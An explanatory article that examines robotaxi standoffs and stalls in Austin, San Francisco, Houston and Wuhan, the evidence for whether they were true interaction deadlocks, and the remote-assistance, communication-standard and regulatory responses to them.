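Driverless taxis that meet on city streets have no auction or karma account to decide which goes first. Waymo (owned by Alphabet), Zoox (owned by Amazon) and Tesla each run their own cars on their own software. Bystanders have filmed several of these cars blocking a road together, and news coverage tends to call any group of stopped robotaxis a standoff.

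Driverless cars are in an interaction deadlock if they are waiting for each other and each would drive on if the others were gone. A car that would stay put anyway has stalled for another reason, such as a broken traffic light. The waiting must be mutual because a car queuing behind a stalled one would also drive on if the stalled car were gone. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing why each car stopped, which companies rarely publish.

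### Three companies on one narrow street

The best-known deadlock between driverless taxis from different companies happened in Austin, Texas, in October 2026, on a street with parked cars along both sides. According to 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese news article, a Waymo and a Zoox met head-on, and a Tesla Cybercab got caught in the jam. The person who filmed it said the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab reversed to make room. The Cybercab went back and forth several times, but the street stayed blocked. The article doesn't describe what the Zoox did, how long the jam lasted or how it ended. Herger calls it the first three-way standoff on film, after earlier "duels" between two cars.

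If the witness was right, the Cybercab's movements were closer to livelock than to deadlock. When two robots meet at a doorway, only one has to yield, but with three cars, more than one may have to. If the Cybercab was behind the Zoox, for instance, both would have had to back out before the Waymo could pass.

凤凰网 infers that the cause was separate algorithms that cannot negotiate the right of way, which would fit the equilibrium mismatch that makes game-theoretic planners collide or stall. But the article includes no explanation from any of the three companies, and a car whose software had classified the gap as too narrow would look the same on video.

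Herger's broader explanation is that developers prepared these cars for erratic human drivers, but the cars now meet other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. This is plausible, since learned driving policies also do worse among unfamiliar partners, but one video isn't enough to confirm it.

### A Cybercab between two Waymos

The second Austin case, in early November 2026, began with a driving error. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relies on an account by Chase Dowling, who was riding in the Cybercab. Dowling wrote that a Waymo turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane just as a second Waymo came up behind the Cybercab. Dowling's photographs show the first Waymo nose to nose with the Cybercab and the second close behind it. Alvarez doesn't report how long this lasted or what ended it.

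The first Waymo and the Cybercab were blocking each other, but their positions were not symmetrical because the Waymo was in the wrong lane. Ordinary traffic rules therefore already determined that the Waymo should move. The Cybercab could not have reversed to make way because the second Waymo was behind it. Both Waymos belonged to the same fleet, so their operator could in principle have told either one to back up. Why the first Waymo took the wrong lane is unknown.

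### The two same-company cases that researchers cite

Qi and colleagues motivate their coordination method with two news videos of cars from a single company, one at a narrow junction without traffic lights, the other in a parking lot. They argue that the cars could not take different roles because they ran identical strategies. News reports about the two events point to other causes.

The first video, which they date to 2024, appears to show a jam in Houston in September 2023. Several empty cars from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, stopped at the junction of Montrose Boulevard and Hawthorne Street. FOX 26 Houston's *Self driving cars in Houston stop, block intersection after thunderstorm* reports that a storm had turned all the junction's traffic lights red. Police directed traffic around the cars, according to Axios' *Driverless Cruise cars are already on Houston streets*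 (2023). Cruise told the television station KHOU that all the cars cleared the junction autonomously, most within about four minutes. A single Cruise car would also have stopped at a light that stayed red, so these were separate stalls with a common cause.

The second video shows Waymos honking at one another in a San Francisco parking lot in 2024. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* attributes the noise to a safety feature that sounds the horn when another vehicle reverses towards the car. Waymo had rented the lot to park its cars at night, and the horns set off chain reactions as the cars manoeuvred. The honking began on July 28. *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess* (Pena, 2024) reports that two software changes stopped it for a while. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reports that it later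 resumed.

The cause of this event is known, and shared software contributed to it because every car had the same horn rule. But the coverage is about noise and doesn't mention cars being unable to get in or out. The impossibility proof for identical machines doesn't depend on either event, but neither is good evidence that the problem occurs on real roads.

### Same-company cases closer to a deadlock

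California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes a better candidate for a deadlock, shown in a video from November 2024. Two Waymos were stuck behind an Amazon van. A third had stopped while apparently trying to pass the van from the opposite direction, and a fourth was behind it. The space beside the van was a bottleneck, like the doorway. The cars ran the same company's software, and those at the back may have kept the front ones from reversing. But the only evidence is one short clip. The company gave no explanation, and there is no record of how long the cars were there or how they got out.

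In the best-documented case, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco on December 6, 2025. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) describes two cars that seemed to have hit each other and a third stopped facing them. Waymo confirmed to reporters that two of its cars had made minor contact during a multi-point turn, and that its roadside staff drove the cars away. Landymore's *Two Self-Driving Waymos Just Crashed Into Each Other, Trapping a Third Waymo* adds that a worker got into one car and backed it up, after which the other drove off and then stopped again. None of these accounts gives how long the blockage lasted.

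The cars therefore did touch, but it has not been established why they stayed put afterwards. Banafa, an AI expert interviewed by California Insider, suggested that too much caution in tight spaces can lead to indecision. It seems at least as likely that the cars were designed to wait for a person after a collision. If so, the two that touched were waiting for a person, and the third was waiting for them to move.

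In September 2023, a group of Cruise cars jammed San Gabriel Street in Austin. InsideEVs' *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Causes Gridlock On Austin Street* describes them crawling along with their hazard lights on, some facing each other. Cruise blamed heavy foot and vehicle traffic in a statement to The Drive (*Cruise Robotaxis Cause Austin Street Gridlock Due to 'Heavy' Pedestrian Traffic*), but InsideEVs points out that the footage shows few people nearby. The jam could have come from how the cars interacted with each other, but Cruise's explanation doesn't settle the question.

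### Stalls that look like deadlocks

Many of the longest blockages involved no negotiation between cars. Wilson's *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'* reports that in June 2026, two Waymos stood at a traffic light through ten green phases. The driver behind them called 911, and the cars still had not moved after 50 minutes. The light had already given them the right of way, so they were not negotiating who would go first.

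Stalls can also affect a large part of a fleet at once. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, more than 1,500 Waymos stalled in traffic lanes or at junctions where the traffic lights were out. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The stalled cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

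Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but some of them stalled during a major power failure. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports Waymo's explanation that a car occasionally asks for a confirmation check before it proceeds. Waymo also said that its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day. Some of the stalled cars may have been waiting for each other, because four cars at a four-way stop can each wait for the next. The published figures don't separate those from cars that were waiting for confirmation.

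Fortune (2026) reports that more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze at the same time in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026, trapping passengers for up to two hours. The simultaneous stop suggests a shared system failure, because a hundred separate right-of-way conflicts would not begin together.

Crowds can have a similar effect. Waymos blocked San Francisco junctions after the fireworks on July 4, 2026, and some drivers were stuck for more than three hours, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Tow trucks removed several Waymos whose batteries had run out.

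### How cars get moving again

Some jams clear by themselves, as the one in Houston did. In others, a car contacts its company for help. The December 2025 power cut showed that a single event can make more cars need help at once than staff can attend to.

Remote assistance would work best when all the cars belong to one company. An operator who can see both cars can choose which one should back up, so the company briefly acts as a central planner. If the cars belong to different companies, each operator can direct only their own company's car. A Waymo operator and a Tesla operator who can't talk to each other could both tell their cars to wait or both tell them to go, although people watching live would probably notice the problem and fix it sooner than the cars would.

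Staff at the scene can sometimes drive the cars away, as Waymo's did in the dead-end street. This is harder with a Zoox, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Police and firefighters often arrive before company staff, and first responders moved at least two of the Waymos that stalled in the power cut. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Austin trains its first responders to troubleshoot self-driving cars.

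Companies can also change the software afterwards. Waymo promised a fleet-wide update after the power cut, and it recalled 3,900 cars over their behaviour in construction zones, according to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*. One update can correct a mistake across a whole fleet, but the first fix doesn't always last, as the honking showed. Updating one company's cars also can't settle how they and another company's cars should deal with each other, unless the updated cars always give way.

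### Messages between companies

凤凰网 reports that the three companies' robotaxis in Austin cannot exchange messages with each other. Two cars that meet could often decide which goes first by exchanging random numbers once, but both companies would have to adopt the same protocol and trust what the other's car sends.

Standard J3216 from SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines four kinds of cooperation between vehicles: sharing their status, sharing their intentions, seeking agreement on a joint plan, and following instructions from outside. Sharing status would add little on a narrow street, because the cars can already detect each other's positions and speeds. Sharing intentions helps if one car has already decided what to do, but two undecided cars need to agree on a joint plan. The standard doesn't require any company to build the equipment for these kinds of cooperation.

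In 2017 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed requiring new cars to broadcast basic information such as their position and speed. The rule would have covered only the simplest kind of communication between vehicles, and NHTSA withdrew the proposal in 2023.

Qi and colleagues note that delays, interference and ambiguous protocols can disrupt messages between vehicles, especially those of different designs, so their method infers the other car's intention from its motion instead. The two approaches could be combined, with motion as the fallback when no message arrives.

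### What regulators can do

Regulators have mostly dealt with one company's behaviour at a time. When Cruise cars froze at junctions and blocked emergency responders in August 2023, California could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to a California State Assembly paper. China suspended new autonomous-driving permits nationwide a few weeks after the Wuhan stoppage. In 2017, Texas banned its cities from regulating self-driving cars, and the state's own new rules were not due to take effect until May 2026.

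Federal rules may go further. In July 2026, NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, and later that month said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) proposes that these standards define what a remote helper may authorise, how the company logs each action and how quickly it can withdraw the authority. The proposal covers emergencies, roadworks, school buses and blocked lanes, but not meetings between two companies' driverless cars.

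### How often this happens

Nobody has published a rate for deadlocks between driverless cars. The Texas Tribune reported in March 2026 that Austin had logged 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, but that count covers problems of every kind. Houston has tracked calls to its 311 and 911 lines about these vehicles.

Federal data don't fill the gap because they cover crashes. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), companies have had to report crashes that caused or may have caused death, injury or property damage since 2021. The rules originally covered any physical contact, but a June 2025 change set reporting thresholds. Cars that block a street for an hour without touching would not appear in these records, and a very light contact may not either.

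The two Austin cases became public within about ten days of each other, roughly two months after Tesla opened its Cybercab service there to the public on September 4. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and people are more likely to film a three-way standoff than an ordinary meeting in which one car gives way.

Meetings between robotaxis from different companies will probably become more common, though. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's in one week of October 2026, although Waymo's drove seven times as many nationally. If two companies' cars are equally common on the same streets and meet at random, half of all meetings between robotaxis are between cars from different companies. If both fleets then double on the same streets, the number of these mixed meetings roughly quadruples.
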